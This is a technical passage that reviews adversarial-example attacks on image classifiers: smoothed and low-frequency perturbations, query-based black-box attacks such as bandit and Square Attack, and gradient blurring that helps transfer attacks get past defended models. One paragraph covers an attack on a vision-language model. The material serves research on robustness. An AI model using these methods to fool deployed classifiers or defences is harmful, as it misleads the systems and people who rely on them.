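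Attacks can still succeed despite such losses because common budgets are several times larger than necessary. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues ran FGSM on Inception v3 with several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. FGSM succeeded on 97% of the images the network had classified correctly, and the perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 5.92. Spread evenly over the network's 268,203 inputs, that norm is a change of about 0.011 per value on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. On the same scale, a fifth of the gain at ε = 0.05 equals the full gain at ε = 0.01, so the two experiments roughly agree.

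A success rate measured at a large perturbation budget can miss most of the attack strength lost by requiring smooth perturbations. The size of the smallest successful perturbation is a more sensitive measure of that loss.

### A fixed frequency cutoff

Guo, Frank and Weinberger measured that size in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018). They used the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's squared ℓ2 norm and a loss that reaches zero once the model mislabels the image. They made the perturbation smooth by expressing the gradient as a sum of cosine patterns and keeping only the lowest frequencies. The projection formula still applies, but P now removes high frequencies instead of averaging over tiles.

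Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 2,352 of the 150,528 numbers that describe a perturbation. The attack still succeeded on every ImageNet photograph, but the mean squared error rose by a factor of 2.5, from 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.94 × 10⁻⁵. The ℓ2 norm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.6, whereas the formula would give a factor of 8 if the gradient's energy were spread evenly over all frequencies.

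With 1/16 of the frequencies in each direction, success fell to 95.5% and the norm was about 2.4 times the original. With 1/32, which leaves only 147 numbers, success fell to 56%.

If the loss were linear, a factor of 1.6 would mean that the lowest 1.6% of components hold about 40% of the gradient's energy. This estimate also assumes that both searches found the smallest perturbation available to them, which is doubtful for C&W.

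### Smoothing that follows the image's edges

A fixed cutoff applies equally to a clear sky and a patch of grass. Zhang and colleagues instead made the perturbation smooth where the photograph is smooth and let it change sharply at edges within the photograph.

Their method links each pixel to its neighbours. The link between pixels i and j has a weight w_ij, which is large if the pixels have similar colours and close to zero if an edge separates them. Given any pattern z, the smoothed pattern r is the one that minimizes

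(α/2) Σ w_ij ‖r̂_i − r̂_j‖² + (1 − α)‖r − z‖²,

where r̂_i is r_i divided by the square root of the total weight of pixel i's links. The first term penalizes differences between strongly linked pixels, and the second keeps r close to z. The parameter α, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.997 on ImageNet, controls the strength of the smoothing. A final rescaling ensures that smoothing leaves a constant pattern unchanged.

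The main attack, sC&W, searches over z and uses the smoothed pattern r as the perturbation:

1. It smooths z and adds the result to the image.
2. It computes the C&W objective and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. It passes this gradient back through the smoothing to get the gradient with respect to z.
4. It updates z and repeats, keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

A simpler attack smooths the gradient at each step of ℓ2 PGD. The table shows the success rate of each attack and the average ℓ2 norm of its successful perturbations.

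| Attack | MNIST network | Inception v3 | ResNetV2-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%, 1.71 | 100%, 1.80 | 100%, 3.63 |
| PGD with smoothed gradient | 97%, 3.36 | 96%, 2.10 | 93%, 4.80 |
| C&W | 100%, 2.49 | 99%, 4.91 | 99%, 9.84 |
| sC&W | 100%, 1.97 | 99%, 3.00 | 98%, 5.99 |

On both ImageNet networks, sC&W had almost the same success rate as C&W and needed a norm 39% smaller. In the journal version of *Smooth adversarial examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020) conclude that smoothness has no drawback in the white-box setting except longer computing time. On Inception v3, sC&W took 205 seconds per image, compared with 47 for C&W.

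The PGD results are evidence against that conclusion. C&W could have used any perturbation that sC&W found, so its larger norms show that its search was poor. Unrestricted PGD found smaller perturbations than either of them on all three networks. Smoothing the gradient in PGD raised the average norm by 17% on Inception v3 and by 32% on ResNetV2-50, and it also lowered the success rate. The averages exclude images on which the attack failed, so they probably understate how much smoothing weakens the attack.

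Zhang and colleagues suggest that C&W did badly because of how its optimizer, Adam, handles the penalty on the norm. Besides smoothing, C&W and sC&W also differ in how they keep pixel values between 0 and 1. C&W uses a change of variables, while sC&W clips the values.

The smoothing in sC&W makes some perturbations harder to reach but, in principle, rules none out. For any α below 1, it is an invertible linear map, so every perturbation has a z that produces it, and the objective does not penalize the size of z. At α = 0.997, however, the smoothing can shrink a pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels by a factor of several hundred, so a search that starts from z = 0 tends to find smooth patterns first.

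### Why edge-following can cost less than a uniform blur

Suppose an object's outline runs through the middle of a row of six pixels, and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1). With two-pixel tiles, the middle tile straddles the outline and its gradient averages to zero, which leaves 82% of the ℓ2 gain. Two three-pixel tiles that meet at the outline keep all of the gain, even though the attacker chooses only two values instead of three. A perturbation that follows edges therefore loses less of the gain than a uniformly blurred one if the gradient changes where the image does.

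The size of the perturbation an attacker needs also depends on the image's texture. A uniform blur removes fine detail from the perturbation everywhere, while the image-guided method links dissimilar pixels only weakly and so barely constrains the perturbation in textured regions. In flat regions it smooths strongly, and the attacker may need a much larger perturbation. Zhang and colleagues report that on MNIST, where digits have large areas of pure black or white, the smoothed gradient was only weakly correlated with the original and smoothing nearly doubled the norm that PGD needed. Some of the largest sC&W perturbations on ImageNet were for images with flat stripes.

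Zhang and colleagues contrast their results with the threefold increase in distortion they cite for Guo and colleagues' method. That figure is rounded and refers to squared error. The ℓ2 norm, which the table above uses, increases by a factor of about 1.6. The methods also differ in more than image guidance, because Guo and colleagues removed the high frequencies completely instead of weakening them.

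The smooth perturbations were harder to see. On 93% of the ImageNet photographs, sC&W scored better than C&W on the measure of visible distortion that had agreed best with human ratings in an earlier comparison. An attacker limited by visibility instead of a norm might therefore be able to use a larger smooth perturbation. This does not apply to every kind of smoothness. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) found in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that low-frequency perturbations were visible at an ℓ∞ budget of 16 grey levels out of 255.

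Smoothing reduced attack success more against an Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks. sC&W succeeded on 75% of images and C&W on 95%, at similar norms. Unrestricted PGD still succeeded on every image, but PGD with a smoothed gradient succeeded on only 69%. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, however, sC&W succeeded more often than C&W, on 99% of images compared with 93%.

### Comparisons at equal budget

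Sharma and colleagues tested whether limiting a perturbation to low frequencies helps because those frequencies are special or because any limit makes the search easier. They ran an iterated sign attack with momentum on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each restricted version kept the same number of cosine components, chosen from low, middle, high or random frequencies. The low-frequency version always beat the other restricted versions. The projection formula predicts this result if low frequencies hold more of the gradient's energy than the same number of components elsewhere.

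The low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted one against NASNet, an ordinarily trained network. Against an adversarially trained network, it did better with a single step, but with ten steps it did better only when the attacker needed a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the restriction limits the attack only once there are enough steps for the unrestricted version to succeed consistently.

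The single-step result is consistent with the first-order argument. The unrestricted sign step maximizes the first-order gain, so a restricted step within the same budget can do more damage only if the loss curves. Sharma and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leaves a weakness at low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* offers some support. In two convolutional networks, low and middle frequencies did the damage after adversarial training, whereas middle and high frequencies did it after ordinary training. A smoothness rule should therefore weaken an attack more against an ordinary convolutional network than against an adversarially trained one.

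In a more recent white-box comparison, restricting PGD to low frequencies barely reduced its success rate. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 grey levels on 400 multiple-choice questions. Unrestricted PGD succeeded on 81.25%, low-frequency PGD on 79% and high-frequency PGD on 82.25%. The low-frequency attack failed on nine more questions than the unrestricted one, a difference that could be due to chance.

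The high-frequency attack succeeded on four more questions than the unrestricted attack, although the unrestricted attack could have used the same perturbations. Random noise also changed about half of the model's answers, whichever frequencies it contained. A model this easy to disturb is a poor test of how much smoothness weakens an attack, and a smaller perturbation budget might have shown a clearer difference between the attacks.

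How an attack enforces a restriction can matter more than the restriction itself. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped how much an ℓ1 attack could change any single value. The cap spreads the perturbation over more pixels but does not require neighbouring pixels to be alike. Across 18 settings with ordinary models, caps of at most 32 grey levels kept a median of 97% of the uncapped attack's success. Applying the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more success than clipping the finished perturbation, because the attack can then move its budget elsewhere instead of losing the part that is clipped.

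*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) matches attack budgets by volume instead of by norm. It describes perturbations with Gabor functions, which are short wave patterns with a position and a frequency, and requires that δ·Mδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M allows some patterns to be larger than others. Kouni and colleagues chose the limits so that this set of perturbations had the same volume as the set allowed by the ℓ∞ budget of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On the models it attacked directly, the method succeeded almost exactly as often as AutoAttack.

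Two sets of perturbations with equal volume can allow attacks of different strength. The best first-order gain under their limit is ε√(g·M⁻¹g), which depends on how far the set extends in the direction of the gradient. In two dimensions, an ellipse with half-axes of 10 and 0.1 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but for the gradient (1, 1), the best gain is 10.0 in the ellipse and 1.4 in the circle. The near-equal success rates therefore do not show how much the structure would weaken the attack at a fixed norm.

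## How shared gradients within tiles help attacks that only query the model

An attacker who cannot compute the gradient has to find a good direction by trial and error. Requiring the perturbation to be constant within tiles leaves far fewer directions to search. This restriction lowers the best attainable gain, but it can make a reasonably good perturbation much easier to find.

### Estimating a gradient from losses

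If the model returns class probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss. Two queries then give its slope in any direction u:

(L(x + ηu) − L(x)) / η ≈ g·u,

where η is a small step. Testing one pixel at a time recovers the whole gradient, but for Inception v3 it takes the 268,204 queries mentioned earlier.

Random directions give a rougher estimate of the gradient but take fewer queries. The attacker measures the slope along k random directions of length 1, multiplies each direction by its slope and adds up the results. In d dimensions, one random direction typically has a cosine similarity of 1/√d with the gradient, or about 0.002 for Inception v3. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so k of them capture about k/d of the gradient's squared length, and the estimate has a cosine similarity of about √(k/d) with the gradient. For Inception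 v3, 100 queries give a similarity of 0.019, and reaching 0.1 takes about 2,700 queries. For a fixed accuracy, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

An earlier attack, which uses natural evolution strategies (NES), works this way. Ilyas and colleagues used 100 queries for each estimate under an ℓ∞ budget and 10 under an ℓ2 budget, then took a step and made a new estimate. They argued that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient, because its estimate nearly equals the least-squares estimate (the shortest vector that agrees with all the measured slopes). Their error bound is too loose to prove this. For 300,000 pixels and 100 queries, it allows the two estimates' inner products with g to differ by 1.25‖g‖₂², but the least-squares product can never exceed the NES product by more than ‖g‖₂². Random directions are nearly orthogonal,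 which is a better reason to expect the two estimates to agree.

### The gain from tiling

Now suppose that the attacker tries only directions that are constant within tiles of n pixels. There are d/n tiles, and only the tile-averaged gradient Pg affects the slope. A random direction of length 1 therefore has a typical slope of ‖Pg‖₂/√(d/n). If pixels within a tile have correlation ρ, the projection formula from the previous section gives ‖Pg‖₂ ≈ ‖g‖₂√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n), so the typical slope is

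(‖g‖₂/√d) · √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The first factor is the slope along an ordinary random direction, and the second is the gain from tiling.

| Pixels per tile | ρ = −0.02 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
| 36 | 0.55 | 1 | 2.83 | 4.30 |

At ρ = 0, tiling gains nothing, because the smaller search space contains a proportionally smaller share of the gradient's energy. With 16 pixels per tile and ρ = 0.2, a random tiled direction is twice as well aligned with the gradient as a random untiled one. Since alignment grows with the square root of the number of queries, the attacker needs a quarter as many to reach the same alignment. On Inception v3, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.1 would take about 670 queries instead of 2,700. But tiling would limit the similarity to 0.5, regardless of the number of queries.

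As square tiles widen, the gain levels off, while the upper limit on the cosine similarity between the tiled and original gradients keeps falling. The gain equals this similarity times the tile's width in pixels. If the spatial correlation decays exponentially with a decay length of one pixel, the gain is 1.4 for tiles two pixels wide and 2.0 for tiles six pixels wide, and never exceeds about 2.5. At a width of 20 pixels, the similarity is therefore below 0.13. Tiles much wider than the decay length reduce the attainable similarity and save hardly any additional queries.

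### The bandit attack

Ilyas and colleagues combined tiling with a running estimate of the gradient. They call the method a bandit attack, after the branch of optimization in which a player learns only the outcome of the action it has just taken. The running estimate v has one value per tile and colour channel. With tiles six pixels wide, that is about 7,450 numbers for Inception v3. Starting from v = 0, the attack repeats four steps:

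1. It draws a random value for each tile, which gives a direction u.
2. It enlarges v + δu and v − δu to the size of the image, adds a small multiple of each to the current image, and queries the model on both. Here δ is a number that sets how far the two probes lie apart.
3. It moves v towards u if the first query gave the higher loss and away from u otherwise, by an amount proportional to the difference.
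4. It enlarges v and uses it in place of the gradient in a PGD step on the image.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the third step uses a multiplicative update that keeps each value of v between −1 and 1. The published pseudocode reverses the sign of the loss difference, so following it literally would lower the loss.

Suppose the gradient is (4, −2, 2, 1), each tile covers two pixels, and the attack tests the tile directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in turn. Enlarged to four pixels, these become (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), with slopes of 5 and −1. Adding 5 × (1, 1) and −1 × (1, −1) gives v = (4, 6), which is proportional to the tile means, 1 and 1.5, so two pairs of queries recover the whole tiled gradient up to scale. In a real attack, the image changes between pairs, but successive gradients are similar enough for old measurements to remain useful.

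When the loss is nearly linear, the bandit attack's gradient estimate v cancels out of the difference between the two queries, so v affects the attack only by storing what earlier queries measured. Because the attack keeps these measurements, it can step after every two queries, up to 5,000 times within a limit of 10,000 queries. NES discards its estimate after every step and can take at most 100 steps under ℓ∞ and 1,000 under ℓ2 within the same limit.

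### What tiling added

Ilyas and colleagues compared NES with the bandit attack, with and without tiles, on Inception v3. The means in the table include only successful attacks, and the last column includes only images on which NES succeeded.

| Budget | Attack | Failures | Mean queries | Mean queries where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandit, no tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
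| ℓ∞ | Bandit with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit, no tiles | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| ℓ2 | Bandit with tiles | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

Adding tiles cut failures by a factor of 2.5 under ℓ∞ and 2.0 under ℓ2. On the images where NES succeeded, it cut queries by factors of 1.7 and 2.4. These improvements are larger than those from memory alone, especially under ℓ2. Tiles were not tested without memory, so the table does not fully separate the two effects.

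A weak correlation would be enough to explain the reduction in queries. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to 1 + (n − 1)ρ, reductions by factors of 1.7 and 2.4 with n = 36 pixels per tile correspond to an average correlation ρ of only 0.02 to 0.04. This estimate is rough because the number of queries also depends on the curvature of the loss and on how the attack sets its steps.

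Ilyas and colleagues write that the full attack fails six times less often than NES under ℓ∞ and three times less often under ℓ2, but their table gives factors of 4.8 and 2.2. They also claim that it needs one-fifth as many queries under ℓ2 on images where NES succeeded, but the query counts, 2,938 for NES and 999 for the full attack, differ by a factor of 2.9.

The tiled attack did worse than NES against VGG16 under ℓ2, failing on 17.2% of images compared with 11.6%, although Ilyas and colleagues had kept the settings tuned for Inception v3. A bug may also have affected these figures. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report in *Square Attack* that the bandit code chose which images to attack without first standardizing the pixel values, which the networks require. With the bug fixed, they measured a failure rate of 10.2% on VGG16 with batch normalization under ℓ2, and 3.4% on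 Inception v3 under ℓ∞. They did not rerun NES, so the corrected results do not give a new estimate of what tiling adds.

### Random noise in tiles

Tiling also makes random noise more harmful when the attacker doesn't estimate a gradient. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, divided ImageNet photographs into tiles and changed every pixel in a tile by either ε or −ε, chosen for each tile at random with equal probability. At ε = 0.05, a single random pattern had a high success rate against three convolutional networks. To first order, tiled noise changes the loss by √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times as much as independent noise of the same size, although half of the patterns lower the loss.

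The success rate peaked at the same intermediate number of tiles for all three networks and every noise level. Under the formula, the gain falls with wider tiles only if gradients at more distant pixels tend to have opposite signs. Curvature in the loss could also cause the fall. Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide and the other two networks take images 224 pixels wide, so the same number of tiles gives wider tiles in Inception v3. That the best number was still the same suggests that the best width depends more on the size of objects in the picture than on the size of the network's filters, but three networks are too few to be sure.

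Meunier and colleagues then searched among tiled patterns with evolution strategies. These methods draw patterns from a probability distribution and shift it towards the patterns that work best. The most successful method, CMA, also learns which tiles should change together. With 50 tiles per side, it succeeded on 99.2% of images against Inception v3 and needed 630 queries on average. Pure random search among patterns with 30 tiles per side succeeded on 37.9%, and half of those successes took six queries or fewer.

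### Searching low frequencies

Guo and colleagues restricted the search to low frequencies instead of tiles. The same reasoning applies to any restricted set of patterns. If the set has m dimensions and contains a share s² of the gradient's energy, a random direction from it is s√(d/m) times as well aligned with the gradient as a random direction from all d dimensions. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction makes √(d/m) equal to 8. If these frequencies contain 40% of the gradient's energy, as estimated from their white-box results, alignment would improve about fivefold.

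They tested this by adding random noise of equal ℓ2 norm to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Noise confined to the lowest eighth of the frequencies fooled ResNet-50 most often, and unrestricted noise least often. They then modified two existing attacks. When NES targeted a particular wrong label, keeping only the lowest half of the frequencies reduced the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444.

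The other was the boundary attack, which sees only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original photograph in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. A modified version with low-frequency noise reduced the median from 4,020 queries to 1,128. Part of this improvement came from fixing the size of the noise step, which reduced the queries per step from two to one. Halving the original figure to account for this leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the change in noise and the other adjustments.

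The best cutoff varied between images, so the attack ran several in parallel and kept dropping the least successful. With a fixed cutoff, wider frequency ranges progressed quickly at first and then stalled, while narrower ones were slower but eventually reached small perturbations. The alignment formula would suggest the opposite, since a smaller search space should speed up progress but limit how far the attack can get.

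### Square Attack

Tiles on a fixed grid have two weaknesses. Their edges rarely match the places where the gradient changes, and the tiles stay the same width throughout the attack. The later Parsimonious attack and SignHunter start with a coarse grid and refine it. Square Attack doesn't use a grid.

The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random sign in each colour channel. At each step, it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation inside to ε or −ε in each channel, and keeps the change only if it brings the model closer to an error, without ever estimating a gradient. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from 50 pixels wide to 3 over 10,000 queries on a 224-pixel image, so the attack makes broad changes first and corrects details later.

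Andriushchenko and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, taking some of the earlier results from the original papers.

| Attack | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with tiles, bug fixed | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | 237 |
| Tiled CMA | 0.8% | 630 | 259 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

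On ResNet-50, they also varied the shape of each update and the number of random signs. All four versions below started from the same stripes and succeeded on every image.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | independent | 401 |
| Scattered at random | one per colour channel | 339 |
| Square | independent | 153 |
| Square | one per colour channel | 73 |

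Sharing a sign within the square halved the number of queries. If the gradient has the same value throughout a square h pixels wide, one shared sign changes the loss about h times as much as independent signs do. This agrees with the tiling formula, which gives √n = h at ρ = 1.

Grouping the pixels into a square helped even when their signs were independent, so similarity between neighbouring gradient values cannot explain the benefit. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute it to convolution, because a square completely covers more filter windows than any other shape with the same number of pixels. With 36 pixels and a filter three pixels wide, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 windows and a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10. Covering a window raises the largest possible change in a filter's output, but whether a random pattern comes near that maximum depends on the filter's weights.

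Giving all three colours the same sign worked worse than giving each its own, and took about as many queries as using independent signs at every pixel. Updates with a shared sign can only lighten or darken a region, so sharing a sign may not help even when the colours are positively correlated.

The starting stripes have identical values down each column but independent values from one column to the next, so they are not smooth. On VGG16 with batch normalization, the median successful attack took one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network in at least half of the successful attacks. On ResNet-50, attacks took 73 queries on average when they started from stripes and 91 when they started from random signs. The ℓ2 version's updates are not smooth either, because each has two adjacent halves with opposite signs.

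### Wide tiles and alternating gradients

Meunier and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found that tiles that are too wide weaken the attack. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so 32 tiles per side means no tiling.

| Tiles per side | Bandit: success | Bandit: mean queries | CMA: success | CMA: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1% | 1,429 | 30.4% | 363 |
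| 20 | 33.8% | 1,802 | 40.2% | 1,676 |
| 32 | 34.8% | 1,993 | 40.2% | 2,311 |

With wide tiles, the attacks needed fewer queries but failed on more images. The mean query counts overstate the saving because they exclude the harder images on which the wide-tile attacks failed. For CMA, going from 20 tiles to 32 produced no additional successes and raised the average number of queries by 38%.

Gradients that alternate in sign are a more fundamental obstacle to tiled attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard gradient and a square two pixels wide. (Their formula multiplies the row and column numbers in the exponent instead of adding them.) The opposite signs cancel, as they do in tile averaging, so to first order a square of any even width has no effect, wherever it is placed. In a square three pixels wide, one pixel is left uncancelled, so a random direction made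 of such tiles is only a third as well aligned with the gradient as an untiled one.

Squares with independent signs avoid this problem, and Andriushchenko and colleagues could prove convergence for that version but not for the faster one. On ResNet-50, using independent signs roughly doubled the number of queries. An attacker who knew that the gradient alternated could do better by giving each tile a small checkerboard with one random sign. This would save as many queries as ordinary tiling does on a constant gradient, because the saving depends on knowing whether neighbouring signs match or differ.

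### Query attacks since 2025

Recent query attacks mostly still change nearby pixels together, but they have moved away from fixed tiles. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces squares with regions that follow the image's contours. If the gradient changes where the image does, pixels in such a region have a higher ρ than those in a square of the same area, and the search gains more from changing them together.

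Low-frequency sampling is also still used. *QEBA* (2020) applied it to attacks with access to only the predicted label, on the grounds that high frequencies contain more noise than useful content. *GSBA^K* (2025) draws noise from the lowest quarter of frequencies in each direction, which leaves 9,408 of the 150,528 dimensions of a 224×224 colour image.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that bases its starting direction on the photograph, with more noise at the frequencies where the photograph varies more. The paper also tries starting directions based on coloured squares and on local similarity in the gradient, and the attack can restrict any of these directions to low frequencies. Image statistics alone do not justify adding more noise where the photograph varies more, because in the linear classifier described earlier, greater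 variance at a frequency lowers the weight there unless the difference between the classes also grows.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs Square Attack and other query attacks on the compressed code of a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The generator then determines how a change to the code spreads over the pixels.

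*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes Square Attack as very powerful and says it needs only a few dozen queries. That figure is closer to the medians above than to the mean of 197 queries on Inception v3.

*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) uses a general-purpose optimizer that does not assume pixels within a tile share gradients, or anything else about images. Both it and Square Attack succeeded on all 100 MNIST digits tested. The optimizer averaged 1,247 steps with ten candidates per step, or about 12,500 evaluations, compared with 887 evaluations for Square Attack. Its perturbations had less than half the ℓ2 norm, 4.68 compared with 9.76 for Square Attack. The two methods had different objectives and stopping rules, so the fourteenfold difference in evaluations can't be attributed to the image assumption alone.

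## Averaging the gradient over neighbouring pixels in transfer attacks

Blurring the surrogate's gradient lowers a transfer attack's first-order gain on the surrogate, but can raise the gain on the target if the blur mostly removes gradient detail the two models do not share. Dong and colleagues arrived at blurring from a different idea, that a perturbation should still work when the image is shifted.

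### From shifted copies to a blurred gradient

Dong and colleagues compared attention maps, which estimate the regions of an image that a model relies on. Ordinary models had similar maps, while defended models relied on different regions. A perturbation computed on one ordinary model may therefore depend too much on that model's regions to fool a defended one. To reduce this dependence, they maximize a weighted sum of the losses on shifted copies of the attacked image,

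Σ w_ij L(T_ij(x + δ), y),

where T_ij moves the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, both between −k and k, and w_ij is the weight given to that shift.

An exact calculation needs one gradient for every shift, which makes 225 gradients per step when k = 7. The shortcut needs only one. By the chain rule, the gradient of L(Tx) with respect to x is T⁻¹g(Tx), which means computing the gradient at the shifted image and then moving it back. Under the assumption described earlier, that g(Tx) ≈ g(x), each term becomes the gradient at the original image, moved by T⁻¹. The weighted sum of these moved copies is the convolution W∗g, where the kernel W contains the weights. FGSM then becomes

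x_adv = x + ε·sign(W∗g).

Iterated attacks can blur the gradient in the same way at every step. The attack comes with a choice of three kernels, each (2k + 1) pixels wide and divided by its sum:

- The uniform kernel gives every shift the same weight.
- The linear kernel gives shift (i, j) the weight (1 − |i|/(k + 1))(1 − |j|/(k + 1)).
- The Gaussian kernel gives it the weight exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)), with σ = k/√3.

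The paper also says the Gaussian kernel extends to 3σ, which would require σ = k/3, so the intended amount of blur is unclear.

On a row of pixels with k = 1, the linear kernel is [1, 2, 1]/4. With zero padding, it turns the gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) into (1.5, 0.5, 0.75, 1). All four signs are now positive, so the gain on the surrogate at ε = 1 falls from 9 to 5. Every pixel still changes by the full ε because the sign step comes after the blur.

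### Results on defended and ordinary models

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 grey levels out of 255. Three of their eight targets were networks trained with ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples computed on other models. The other five process the image before classifying it, for example by removing noise, resizing it at random or compressing it as a JPEG.

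With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel, blurring the gradient raised the success rate of FGSM from 7.0% to 22.3% against IncRes-v2ens, one of the adversarially trained networks. Against HGD, a trained denoiser that won a 2017 defence competition, the rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. The smallest increase was against JPEG compression, from 19.9% to 25.5%.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the eight targets, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The momentum attack takes ten steps, each in the direction of the sign of a running sum of past gradients. The diverse-inputs attack randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient.

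| Attack | No blur | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| Momentum | 14.5 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| Diverse inputs | 19.7 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |

The uniform kernel did worst with all three attacks. Dong and colleagues conclude that larger shifts should get less weight, so that the perturbation still works on the unshifted image. The uniform kernel may also do worse because it reverses the sign of some waves in the gradient. Averaging a wave with a period of 10 pixels over 15 pixels reverses its sign and leaves 22% of its amplitude, so the attack pushes that part of the perturbation in the wrong direction. The linear kernel of the same width is equivalent to applying an eight-pixel uniform average twice, so it weakens waves without reversing any.

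Success rates rose as the Gaussian kernel widened and levelled off beyond 15 × 15. But *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), which used a trained generator network to produce perturbations, found that a kernel of size 3 worked best against adversarially trained models and that larger kernels weakened the attack. That method smooths the generator's output before limiting the perturbation to 10 grey levels. It has no sign step after the blur to restore the lost amplitude, which may be why wide kernels weakened it more.

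The strongest attack used diverse inputs and gradient blurring against four surrogates at once, and succeeded on an average of 82% of images across the eight defences. Without blurring, it succeeded on 62%, so most of its success came from the other components.

For ordinary targets, Dong and colleagues used a 7 × 7 kernel, because ordinary models already rely on similar regions. When the target was the surrogate itself, blurring lowered FGSM's success rate by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the network, and changed the success rates of the two iterated attacks by at most half a point. Those attacks already succeeded on at least 97% of images, so a loss of strength would hardly show in the results.

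The gains on other ordinary models were uneven. On VGG-16 and the older version of ResNet-152, blurring added between 8 and 15 points for every surrogate and attack. On the other targets, it added 1 to 8 points to FGSM, while its effect on the diverse-inputs attack ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.8. Image size may explain the difference. VGG-16 and the older ResNet normally take 224-pixel images, whereas the attacked photographs were 299 pixels wide. Shrinking a photograph removes fine detail, which would weaken an unblurred perturbation more than a blurred one.

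The benefit of blurring also depended on the norm and the type of attack. With all four surrogates, blurring raised the average success of single-step attacks on defended models from 21.4% to 36.0% under an ℓ∞ budget, but only from 20.9% to 21.8% under an ℓ2 budget. With momentum, blurring raised ℓ2 success from 36% to 54%.

### What shift invariance implies

The derivation assumes that convolutional networks recognize an object wherever it is in the picture. But if shifting the image did not change the loss at all, the gradient would move with the image, as shown earlier. Moving each gradient back would cancel the shift, so the average of all 225 would be the original gradient, with no blurring.

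The kernel shortcut requires the gradient to stay the same when the image is shifted. This is exactly true of a linear classifier, which has the same gradient at every image. But shifts leave a linear classifier's output unchanged only if all its weights are equal, and in that case the gradient is already constant across pixels, so blurring it has no effect except at the image borders.

Real networks probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the gradient is m(x) + f, where m moves with the image and f stays at fixed positions. Averaging over actual shifted copies gives m + W∗f, while the shortcut gives W∗m + W∗f. Both methods would therefore blur patterns tied to fixed positions, such as the grids left by downsampling, but only the shortcut would also blur fine detail that moves with the object.

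Dong and colleagues offer loss measurements as evidence, but these support only L(Tx) ≈ L(x), which is a reason to expect little blurring from the exact calculation. A better test would be to compare g(Tx) with both g(x) and Tg(x). Another would be to run the attack with all 225 gradients and check whether it transfers as well as the shortcut.

The paper's explanation based on attention regions also fits poorly with how little the gradient is blurred. A 15 × 15 kernel moves the gradient by at most seven pixels in each direction. Attention maps of the kind used here come from a network's last feature map. In Inception v3, that map is eight cells wide for a 299-pixel image, so each cell covers about 37 pixels. A seven-pixel shift would rarely move the gradient from one model's attention region to another's.

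Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, contrast their method, LI-Boost, with this attack but accept the attack's derivation. LI-Boost keeps the photograph fixed and shifts only the perturbation, maximizing the average of L(x + Tδ, y) over shifts T. This objective provides a sounder reason for blurring. Its gradient with respect to δ is the average of T⁻¹g(x + Tδ), which is exactly W∗g(x) at the start of the attack, when δ is zero. This result requires no assumption about how the network responds to shifted images.

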